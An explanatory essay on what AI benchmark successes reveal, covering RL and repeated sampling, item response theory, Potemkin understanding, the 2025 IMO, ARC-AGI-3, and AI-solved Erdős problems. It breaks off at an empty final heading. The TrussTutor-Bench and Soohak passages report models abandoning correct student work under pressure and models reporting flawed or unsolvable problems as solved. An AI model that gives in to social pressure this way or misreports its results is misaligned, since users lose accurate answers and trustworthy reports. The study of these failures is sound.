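Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that reinforcement learning mostly doesn't give language models reasoning abilities the base model lacks. They compared models before and after this training. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but with many attempts, often hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On this view, a trained model more reliably produces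 solutions the base model could already find, but its solutions are somewhat less varied.

With so many attempts, the untrained models may just be guessing. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was also correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead however many attempts they allowed. But guessing can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues read some of the untrained models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning.

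Another objection is that the training was too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. Experiments with artificial problems by Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) may explain why results differ. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, they found that reinforcement learning added real abilities when problems were just beyond what the model could already do, but not when they were too easy or far too hard.

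Repeated sampling can't completely settle the dispute. A model that fails a problem a thousand times could still have a success rate as high as 0.3%, so someone can always claim that the ability was there all along. That claim matters less than it seems to, because a software buyer benefits when the success rate rises from one in a thousand to one in two, whether or not the ability is new.

Rabanser and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models, which developers train heavily with reinforcement learning, were generally more reliable than other models, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy. If training mainly made existing abilities repeatable, we might expect newer agents to be much more consistent, so these results offer only mixed support for that idea. Reasoning models also differ from the others in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that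 training.

Epoch proposed checking which FrontierMath problems later models solved. If they only solved problems from the 57% that some model had already solved, they would have become more reliable, whereas solving many of the others would mean they had gained new abilities. The best score on Tiers 1 to 3 had reached 87% by June 2026, but Epoch's corrections to the benchmark could account for the whole difference between that score and 57%.

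## Does success on a hard problem extend to easier problems and to other fields?

Solving a problem that would take an expert weeks shows that an AI model can do undergraduate homework only if the problems that are hard for people are also hard for the model. With students, a teacher can expect someone who solves the hardest problem on a mathematics exam to have solved most of the easier ones, because hard problems usually require the skills that easy problems test, plus others.

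### What a hard solve shows about a person

In the 1940s the sociologist Louis Guttman described an ideal case in which problems have a strict order of difficulty, and anyone who solves one also solves every easier one. In this *Guttman pattern*, you can work out which problems a person solved from their total score. Someone who solves three problems out of five must have solved the three easiest, and someone who solves the hardest must have solved all five.

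Real people make slips and lucky guesses, so psychologists use *item response theory*, which replaces the strict order with probabilities. In a common version, a person with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The *discrimination*, a, determines how steeply the chance rises with ability. If a is very large, we get Guttman's strict order back.

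Suppose an exam has five problems with difficulties from −2 to 2, and a is 1 for all of them. The table shows the chances that a strong solver (θ = 2) and a weak one (θ = −1) have of solving each problem.

| Difficulty of the problem | Strong solver | Weak solver |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 73% |
| −1 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 88% | 27% |
| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 2 | 50% | 5% |

The strong solver is about ten times as likely as the weak one to solve the hardest problem. If we know only that someone solved it, we should lean towards thinking they are strong and expect them to do well on the other four. But a strong solver would solve the hardest problem and fail the other four only about once in 73,000 exams, while a weak one would do so about once in 240. If we then learn that they failed all four, that full record is about 300 times as likely for a weak solver as for a strong one, and solving the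 hardest problem now looks like luck.

If all the problems have equal discrimination, the estimate of a person's ability depends only on how many they solve, so someone who solves only the hardest problem gets the same estimate as someone who solves only the easiest. The first result is much rarer, though. Among people who solve exactly one of these five problems, about 64% will have solved the easiest and only 1.2% the hardest, whatever their ability.

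Psychologists use *person-fit statistics* to find such records. The simplest one counts *Guttman errors*, which are pairs of problems where someone solved the harder one and failed the easier one. Our record has four, the most that a single success can produce. Another statistic, *outfit*, measures how surprising each result is given the person's estimated ability, then averages the squares of those measurements. Outfit is usually close to 1, but for this record it is about 10.

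These statistics don't explain why a record is strange. The student may have copied the answer, guessed it, or happened to study that topic the night before. With an AI system, we may also have ranked the problems in the wrong order of difficulty for it. We can often distinguish this from luck by running the system again. A lucky solve will rarely recur, whereas a system with its own order of difficulty will keep solving the same "hard" problem and failing the same "easy" ones.

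Even for people, rankings depend on the format of the test. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 79 problems from *Soohak*, their mathematics benchmark, to five teams of five people, who had four and a half hours. The team of researchers with doctorates scored lower than the best teams of undergraduates with olympiad experience, though this does not show that the undergraduates were better at research. Son and colleagues attribute the result to the format, since a time limit rewards short solutions and a wide range of topics gives specialists little advantage.

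### Do people and models find the same problems hard?

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from 2023 and earlier on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text editing. They rated each question by how hard people would expect it to be. The models made more mistakes on questions people would find harder, but they also made mistakes on very easy ones, so there was hardly any level of difficulty at which a user could trust them without checking. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might still fail to add 3913 and 92. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were mostly on medium and hard questions.

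In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar mistakes by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the examples were hand-picked, they don't show how often these models made such mistakes.

Studies from 2025 found larger differences between what people and models find difficult. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) used item response theory to estimate how hard questions are for models, and compared the estimates with human measures of difficulty, such as expert ratings. Most of the correlations were weak, and on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, most were zero or negative. Yet the estimates worked fairly well for models that had not been used to produce them. The order of difficulty therefore seems to be similar across models but different from the order for people.

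Word puzzles gave a similar result. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists words such as "data" and "papa" that more than 80% of people found and models missed more than 92% of the time, even though the words were clearly in the models' vocabulary. Puzzle difficulty was also more similar between models than between any model and people, though the two comparisons used somewhat different measures.

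On *AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic, the median model scored 58% on easy questions, 50% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. Human annotators assigned the difficulty levels, and they may misjudge what other people find hard. Testing people on the questions is a better way to find out which ones are hard for them.

van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, did this with 200 Dutch puzzles. Each puzzle gives three clues to a single word. For example, "advocaat" is the answer to clues about a football coach (Dick Advocaat), a drink similar to eggnog, and a profession (lawyer). Three native speakers tried each puzzle, and they were right 54% of the time. The table shows how often three models succeeded, depending on how many of the three people did.

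| Model | No one solved it | One person | Two people | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 45.4% | 62.6% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

On average, the puzzles that are harder for people are also harder for these models. If GPT-5.6 Sol solves a puzzle that none of the three people solved, you can expect it to do well on the ones that all three solved, though it still fails about one in twenty of those. Some of its success on the hardest puzzles may come from remembering Wikipedia, which supplied the clues. Van Noord and Voors found 69% of the answers with an ordinary keyword search that matched the clues to Wikipedia's descriptions of 2,087 candidate words.

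Introductory engineering is a harder test for some of the newest models. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 200 problems about trusses, frames of straight bars whose forces students learn to calculate in a first course on statics. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 95.5%, but Claude Fable 5.1 solved only 86.0%. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had scored 88% on the research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4.

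Claude Fable 5.1 usually stopped well before its output limit and gave a complete but wrong answer. Apostolakis and colleagues suggest that it may have spent too little reasoning on problems it treated as routine. It could also have misread the drawings that accompanied the problems, which would be an error in interpreting images more than in mechanics. Each model tried each problem only once, so we don't know how many of these failures would recur.

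A model's rating of a problem as easy gives little assurance that the model will solve it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring in the question. The red herring hurt performance most on problems the models had rated as easy. The models could identify the very hardest problems, but their ratings otherwise barely matched how well they did.

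Models also differ in their weak spots. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested twelve models on everyday questions with a catch, like the one in its title (if you walk, the car stays at home). Weaker open models tended to fail the same questions. Claude Opus 4.7's failures were unlike the other models', and it appeared in all five of the pairs with the least similar failures. This may be partly because a model with few failures can't share many of them with a model that has a lot. Even so, a difficulty scale built from some models may not reveal the gaps in another.

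Solving a hard problem raises the chance that a model will solve easier problems of the same kind, and for the strongest models that chance is often above 90%. But it can't show that the model will solve any particular easy problem, so evaluators have to include easy problems in the test too.

### Can a model use what it seems to understand?

Teachers also assume that a student who can define a concept can use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this assumption usually holds for people. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define a haiku wrongly and make the same mistake when writing one.

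A *keystone* is a set of questions that no person can answer entirely correctly without understanding the concept being tested. But if models can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, they can answer every question correctly and still get the concept wrong. This is called *Potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example of it and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They were wrong about 28% of the time when asked to recognise examples, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

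One possible explanation is that the models had consistent but slightly wrong concepts. To check this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, which a consistent misunderstanding wouldn't explain. The reasoning model o3-mini did so in under 2%.

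The study's main weakness is that it didn't measure how often people fail the same tasks, though it gives examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. The models are also old now, and the low figure for o3-mini suggests that some of the problem may disappear with better reasoning.

A model can memorize the definition of a haiku from the many online, but it can't memorize the solution to an unpublished Tier 4 problem, and finding that solution involves using several concepts together. These results therefore weaken a correct definition as evidence of capability much more than they weaken a solution to a hard problem.

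Tests from 2026 show that an AI system can solve a problem without having the related abilities we tend to assume a solver has, such as judging somebody else's solution or noticing when a question makes no sense.

In *TrussTutor-Bench*, models received a student's correct solution with a message claiming it was wrong because friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems itself but confirmed the student's correct work only 78.0% of the time. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 92.0% and 70.5%.

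Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra did much better, confirming 98.5% and 96.5% of the correct solutions. On problems that a model had solved itself, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution 1.6% of the time and the open model GLM-5.3-Flash 50% of the time. Apostolakis and colleagues didn't test how models respond to correct work when the student asks a neutral question, so we can't say how many of these rejections came from giving in to pressure. But the newest Gemini model rarely made this mistake, so the gap is not a permanent feature of language models.

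Soohak tests whether models identify flawed problems. It has 340 graduate and research-level problems, and 99 that reviewers rejected because they contained contradictions, lacked assumptions or had no unique answer. A model gets credit for a flawed problem only if it identifies the flaw. The scores below are averages over three attempts.

| Model | Research-level problems solved | Flaws identified |
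|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% |
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% |

GLM-5 solved about a third as many research-level problems as Gemini 3 Pro but identified more flaws than any other model. With more reasoning and a larger token budget, the open model GPT-OSS-120B solved 29.7% of the research-level problems at least once in three attempts, up from 18.5%, but Son and colleagues found no comparable improvement on the flawed problems.

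The models may still have been able to see the flaws. GPT-5 identified 61.6% of them at least once in three attempts, so it often noticed a flaw in one run and missed it in another. Apostolakis and colleagues also mention a study of unsolvable mechanics problems in which models could identify the flaw and still report the problem as solved. Models may have a strong habit of answering, which would be easier to train away than an inability to check a question.

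The leading models in the Soohak table date from 2025, so their scores are out of date. It is still a concern that an open problem given to a model may be badly stated, because no answer key will reveal the flaw.

### What did the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad show?

In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), just enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this was mainly evidence of reliability, rather than of the new level of ability many people saw in it, because the problems happened to be a poor test of anything new.

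The argument uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five solved problems were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, which is easy to medium by IMO standards. The sixth was rated 50, and Chen had rated only two other IMO problems since 2000 that high. AI systems had already solved harder problems than the five. Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 in May 2025, and AlphaProof, a specialised system, one rated 40 in 2024. The IMO therefore had no problem in the range where a new ability would have shown up.

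In item response theory, the information a problem provides about a solver's ability is a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the solver's chance of solving it and a is how sharply the problem separates stronger solvers from weaker ones. The information is greatest when P is 50%, and at 95% it is only about a fifth as much. If the models were almost sure to solve five of the contest's problems and almost sure to fail the sixth, the contest provided very little information about where their ability lay between those two levels of difficulty.

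The result was still an achievement. Each company could submit only one solution per problem, and none of the five proofs had a logical gap. Models publicly available at the time did worse. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved the problem rated 25 when given four tries, each selected from 32 drafts, but got only partial credit on the two problems rated 15. Reliably writing proofs that human graders accept is useful, and Epoch AI points out that this ability may matter for other work that computers can't easily check.

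The IMO also shows that a problem's difficulty for people can be a poor guide to its difficulty for models. No public model solved the first problem, which was the easiest for people. It involves covering a triangle of points with straight lines. A person can see that, if the triangle is large enough, one of the lines must run along a side, and removing that line leaves the same problem with a smaller triangle. The experimental models needed paragraphs of algebra for this step, probably because they lack our spatial intuition. The problem rated 25 was the hardest that any of them solved, but the obvious approach worked, and models were already good at that approach.

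Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem rated 25 but not the one rated 5. If we had known only the first result, we would have expected it to solve both.

### Does success in mathematics extend to other fields?

Models that do better on benchmarks in one field tend to do better in other fields. Because the scores are highly correlated, Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In September 2026, Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162.

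Models still perform unevenly across fields. GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics, with 170 on the mathematics index, but its 164 on the software engineering index is below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores is larger than its overall lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude models have tended to do better at software engineering than their general scores would suggest, and worse at mathematics. The gap between their mathematics and general scores may be closing, since it was no more than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

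Models' strengths also vary somewhat within mathematics. On Soohak, Gemini 3 Pro did best in algebra, number theory and analysis, while Grok 4.1 Fast did best in geometry and probability. So a strong result in one field is a good reason to expect a model to be strong in general, but a poor way to choose between two leading models for work in another field.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations for why the scores rise together. One is that they may share a common factor, similar to the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure in people. This factor could be, for example, how long a model can keep up a coherent line of reasoning. The other is that AI companies want every new model to improve in many fields and work on each field separately, for example by buying training data for it.

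If a common factor underlies ability in different fields, a breakthrough in mathematics is some evidence of progress in law or biology. If companies are improving each field separately, it only suggests progress in the other fields they chose to work on.

The correlation fits both explanations, because newer models would beat older ones at almost everything in either case. Comparing models released at about the same time would be more informative. If the models that lead in mathematics usually lead in unrelated fields too, that would favour a common factor, though it could also mean that their developers had bigger budgets. A better test would be to train a model further in one field and see whether it improves in the others. Researchers can also look at tasks that no company had reason to train for.

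There is some evidence that models' abilities extend to unfamiliar tasks. Epoch AI has a benchmark of puzzles from a game whose name it keeps secret, and models have improved at it even though developers probably never trained them on that game. On MirrorCode, a benchmark where models write large software packages from scratch, they do only slightly worse when they have to use a rare programming language. Epoch AI concludes that their reasoning is already quite flexible.

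Scores on the Dutch word puzzles also rose, from 59.2% for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, to 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol about fifteen months later. OpenAI probably did not set out to improve its models at Dutch word puzzles. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 69.9%. Developers train this kind of reasoning largely on mathematics and programming, so what the model learned there seems to help it find Dutch words. A common factor explains this better than separate work on each field, though newer models may also have seen more Dutch text.

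All of these tasks have answers that a computer can check. We know much less about whether the improvement extends to work that is harder to grade, such as giving legal advice or deciding which research question is worth pursuing. The scores probably reflect both a shared reasoning ability, which would explain why they all rise, and extra training in the fields a company prioritises, which would explain why its models do better in some fields than in others.

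### What happened to the games that people find easy?

ARC-AGI-3 used to provide the strongest evidence against inferring too much from a solved hard problem. It is a benchmark of short games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July 2026 newsletter article by Alberto, reports that people reliably score above 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, a big advance on the previous best of 1.5%, by Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% three months earlier.

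By then, AI systems were already solving open problems in mathematics, so their poor results on simple new games could suggest that they lacked something basic that every person has. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, distinguishes *crystallized* intelligence, which draws on what you have already learned, from *fluid* intelligence, which lets you deal with something new. On this view, even very hard mathematics could rely mostly on crystallized intelligence, while a simple new game requires the fluid intelligence that the systems lack.

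The details of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures didn't fit this well. According to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, the model almost always worked out how a game functioned but lost later, when it had to combine what it had learned into a longer plan. Alberto concluded that reaching 50% would take better scaffolding, such as help remembering the plan, rather than more intelligence.

Two months later, ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The model was the same, so the 37-point difference must come from the software around it.

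The second harness may supply what the model itself lacks, but GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol even in the standard harness. It is hard to see how these systems could do so well if they lacked a core ability that the games require. The low scores in July were accurate measurements of the systems of the time, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence of a lasting limit.

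GPT-6 Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't prove that it can cope with anything new. Developers had known the format of the games for months and could have trained their models on similar ones, and ARC Prize does not claim that the model has general intelligence. ARC Prize is already working on ARC-AGI-4. If the best models start near zero again on games that people find easy, critics can fairly say that every generation of AI so far has had gaps that people don't have. To show that one missing ability explains all of these gaps, critics would have to predict which new games the next models will fail, and those failures would have to last longer than the ones on ARC-AGI-3 did.

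## What do AI solutions of open problems show once the failures are counted?

Every model tested on ARC-AGI-3 plays the same games, and its losses lower its score. But when a company announces that its AI model has solved an open problem in mathematics, outsiders usually see only the success. In the best-known case, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture.

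Paul Erdős, a mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems, asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős noticed that a finer grid gives more, about n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, because its diagonals can also have length one. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

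OpenAI (2026) reports that its model found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs one unit apart, for infinitely many n and some fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős had in effect built his grid from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced them with a sequence of ever larger number systems from algebraic number theory. These form grids in many dimensions, and projecting such a grid onto the plane eventually gives more unit distances than a square grid does.

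According to OpenAI, this was a general-purpose reasoning model, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor built to search through proof strategies. OpenAI ran it on "a collection of Erdős problems" but did not say how many problems there were, how often the model tried each one or what the attempts cost. The company did publish an abridged version of the model's reasoning and asked outside mathematicians to check the proof. Nine mathematicians published a simplified version with their comments. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model produced the mathematics in one go, and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, an OpenAI tool.

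After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computation. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* reports from OpenAI's chart that even with the largest token budget, the internal model succeeded only half of the time. That is still a high rate for a problem that had been open for 80 years. These runs are also better evidence of repeatability than the original success, because OpenAI made them after picking the problem. We still don't know how many other problems in the collection the model solved.

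Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the nine, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. But he had at first thought that the model had proved the conjecture, and it was "a big relief" to learn that it had found a counterexample. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky, while a proof seemed to need a major new idea. He didn't claim that the model had merely been lucky. Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, found that it went quickly through a vast number of ideas, then worked out the details methodically once it reached the crucial one.

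Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert without the hint could try every hint of that length. There are 2^k hints of k bits, so he proposes a measure like 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to reconstruct the proof from the right hint. Trying every 10-bit hint takes about a thousand attempts, and trying every 30-bit hint takes about a billion. A tireless system therefore has a large advantage over people on problems with short hints, and a much smaller one on the rest. Gowers guesses that the hint for the unit distance problem is fairly short, but he expected AI systems to soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked.

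Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the result the first produced autonomously by AI that he found exciting in itself. He also noted that the best such results have come from "trawling through entire problem lists" and solving some portion of them. Even a system that rarely succeeds will solve something if the list is long enough. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, added that the result doesn't show all the times AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof.

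### Could an older model have done it?

Erik Hoel argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* that a claim about a model's new capability needs controls. OpenAI would have to show that its earlier models could not solve the same problem. Without that evidence, the success might come from a long search through Erdős problems, an unusually easy problem, or better elicitation.

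Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, soon got the publicly available GPT-5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. Ma told the model that a disproof was already known, asked it for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to develop one of them. Hoel, who read the whole exchange, considers these hints so slight that a simple program could supply them, and suggests that the model already had the ability to find the disproof.

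The hints may be worth more than that. Gowers's example of a first hint for this problem is to look for a counterexample. The hint can be given in a single bit, but he thinks it should count for more because most people believed the conjecture. Gowers had worked on the problem a little and never thought of trying to disprove it. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, lists a serious attempt at disproof among the unlikely things that had to coincide before anyone could find the construction. Ma's model started with the information that the conjecture was false. The internal model didn't have that information, but according to Shankar it spent most of its reasoning looking for a counterexample.

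Knowing the answer can also help a person decide which of the model's ideas is worth developing. Hoel replies that a program could have the model pursue every idea to the end. That would remove the human choice, but the work needed for a success would include the work on all the ideas that failed.

A reproduction after publication can therefore show that an older model can carry out the argument once pointed in the right direction, provided it couldn't look up the proof, but not that it would have found that direction unaided. One reproduction doesn't give a success rate either, since people who tried and failed with other models had little reason to say so. When Gowers publicised Ma's result, Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier, which is a claim about rates. Running both models many times on the same problem, with the same budget and no hints, would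 test that claim. Older models without web access remain good controls even after publication, because their training data can't contain a proof that didn't yet exist.

Wood makes a similar point about people. She believes the mathematicians who studied the solution would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together and they had spent as long looking for one. But nobody had a particular reason to do that before the model's proof appeared.

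### What announcements leave out

In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* quoted the mathematician Terence Tao on AI's "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". He made the criticism more systematic that summer in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. His *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) states the disputed claim as a template: in the near future, some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some rate of success. Each "some" is a blank to fill in. A single announced solution supports the claim only for very small values, such as one tool and one task, and usually leaves the expense and the success rate blank.

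Tao gives four reasons why most of the public evidence can't fill in more of the blanks:

- Companies and researchers announce successes and keep quiet about failures.
- They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they paid for.
- It is often unclear how much human guidance the system received.
- The solution may already exist, in whole or in part, in the literature.

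Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. If only one model has tried a problem, we can't tell from its success whether it is better than the others or when AI systems first became able to solve the problem. This point generalizes Hoel's complaint about controls.

The unit distance result has most of these weaknesses, but it seems to have had little human guidance, since the model wrote the original argument alone. Contamination is harder to judge. The argument relies on known work by number theorists, which Wood says the AI's paper did not properly cite, but nobody had applied that work to this problem in this way. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from copying a published solution to combining known techniques in a new way, which is how a lot of good human research works too. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a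 much stricter test from the mathematician Peter Sarnak, who would give a theorem prover the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, a famous result in number theory, and withhold all outside data and theory.

Successes can look different when researchers also report the failures. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Google said that its system had solved nine open Erdős problems. A paper by George Tsoukalas and colleagues seems to describe the same work. Their agent tried all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers and researchers had by then translated into Lean, and it resolved nine of them, or 2.5%. The nine statements belong to only seven problems, because some problems have several parts or variants. Adamczewski and Bloom count four of the seven as unambiguously solved.

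### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

FrontierMath Erdős, which Adamczewski and Bloom built to avoid these weaknesses, fixes the list of problems before any model is tested on them. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems on his website that were still open in August 2026. He picked those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and required that a human solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The selection reflects his own judgment. Seven of the problems are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, so a single new idea might conceivably solve several of them.

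Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no human help or internet access, but it can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It succeeds if it proves the conjecture or its negation in Lean. A separate program, rather than a human referee, then checks that the proof establishes exactly the right statement and uses no extra assumptions.

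A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Epoch estimates that GPT-6 Astra's benchmark run cost roughly $20,000.

GPT-6 Astra's score depends partly on a pricing error. Its prices weren't yet public, so the harness used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore counted only solutions that cost $300 or less at the true prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1. With a budget of about $550, the score would have been three out of 68.

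For two successes in 68, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 10%, while no successes in 68 is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4%, so the scores alone barely distinguish GPT-6 Astra from the other models. The evidence is much stronger when it includes Epoch AI's further attempts at the same problems with GPT-6 Astra, which used larger budgets and various changes to the agent.

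| Problem | What it asks | Outcome | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How large must numbers be if all their subsets have different sums? | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if every finite part is almost two-colourable? | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the pairwise sums of n numbers? | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
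| 548 | Does a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Which growth rates are possible for the largest network that avoids a given pattern? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Excluding the benchmark run that first drew attention to problem 74, GPT-6 Astra solved it in all five further attempts, and each solution cost less than $300. The other four models tried once each and failed. If all nine attempts had been equally likely to succeed, the five successes would all have gone to GPT-6 Astra only once in 126 times. The changes to the agent make this comparison less clean than the benchmark itself, but the difference is hard to attribute to luck.

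### Repeatable, but only on a few problems

GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once, and 14 of its 20 attempts at those five succeeded. That rate slightly overstates its reliability on them, because they include only problems it solved at least once. Dropping one success for each leaves nine successes in 15 attempts. The model never solved the other 63, so its average success rate across all 68 conjectures was only about 5%.

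Seeing GPT-6 Astra solve problem 126 four times would rule out a fluke, but it would be almost no evidence about the rest of the list, so it would not show that the model can now resolve important open problems on demand. GPT-5.4 showed nearly the opposite pattern on Tier 4, where it rarely solved Naskręcki's problem but solved 38% of the tier over ten runs.

If a model keeps finding different ways to solve a problem, the problem may also have had several accessible solutions that people overlooked. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, as do the four proofs of problem 126, so the model's success didn't depend on finding one particular argument. All three arguments for problem 126 are elementary and fairly short. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that the number of primes grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n,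 and the best of the three proofs improves this lower bound to the square root of n.

A short proof can still be hard to find. GPT-6 Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture (problem 548), which had been open since 1962, in only one of three attempts, although Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant. He considers the proof for problem 571 the most difficult of the five and says that understanding how it relates to earlier work will take time. Three of the five solutions are proofs, which weakens the reason for Gowers's relief that the unit distance result was only a counterexample. The proofs may still have short hints in his sense, which human experts will have to work out.

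Epoch ran 56 of the 63 unsolved conjectures to completion between two and five times each, for a total of 172 attempts. About three attempts each is too few to show that any particular conjecture is out of reach, since a model that solves a problem one time in three will fail three times in a row 30% of the time. The failures are stronger evidence about the group. If the model could solve five of the 56 at that same rate, and tried each three times, all 15 attempts would fail only about 0.2% of the time. So there probably aren't many more problems on the list like 548 and 571 for this version of GPT-6 Astra at these budgets.

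All of GPT-6 Astra's attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Its benchmark run alone cost roughly $10,000 per solution. The extra spending produced three more solutions and all the information about repeated attempts.

These results may understate what AI systems can do in mathematics, for two reasons. The first is that the benchmark requires a proof in Lean. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the AI's proof of the unit distance result took 18 pages in ordinary language, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines of code. Most of that code derives a deep theorem that the original proof could cite but the Lean library lacked. A model that found the same proof during the benchmark might well have scored zero. So a failure on FrontierMath Erdős can mean either that the model had no proof or that it had one and ran out of money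 while formalising it.

The other reason is that Bloom could choose only from problems that were still unsolved, and AI users had been working through his website for months. He estimates that AI had already solved three to five problems of this calibre, including the unit distance problem. Including them would raise the share solved by any AI system from 7% to between 11% and 14%. Epoch AI's description of the capability as "real but still fairly uncommon" would still fit.

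### Other ways of counting

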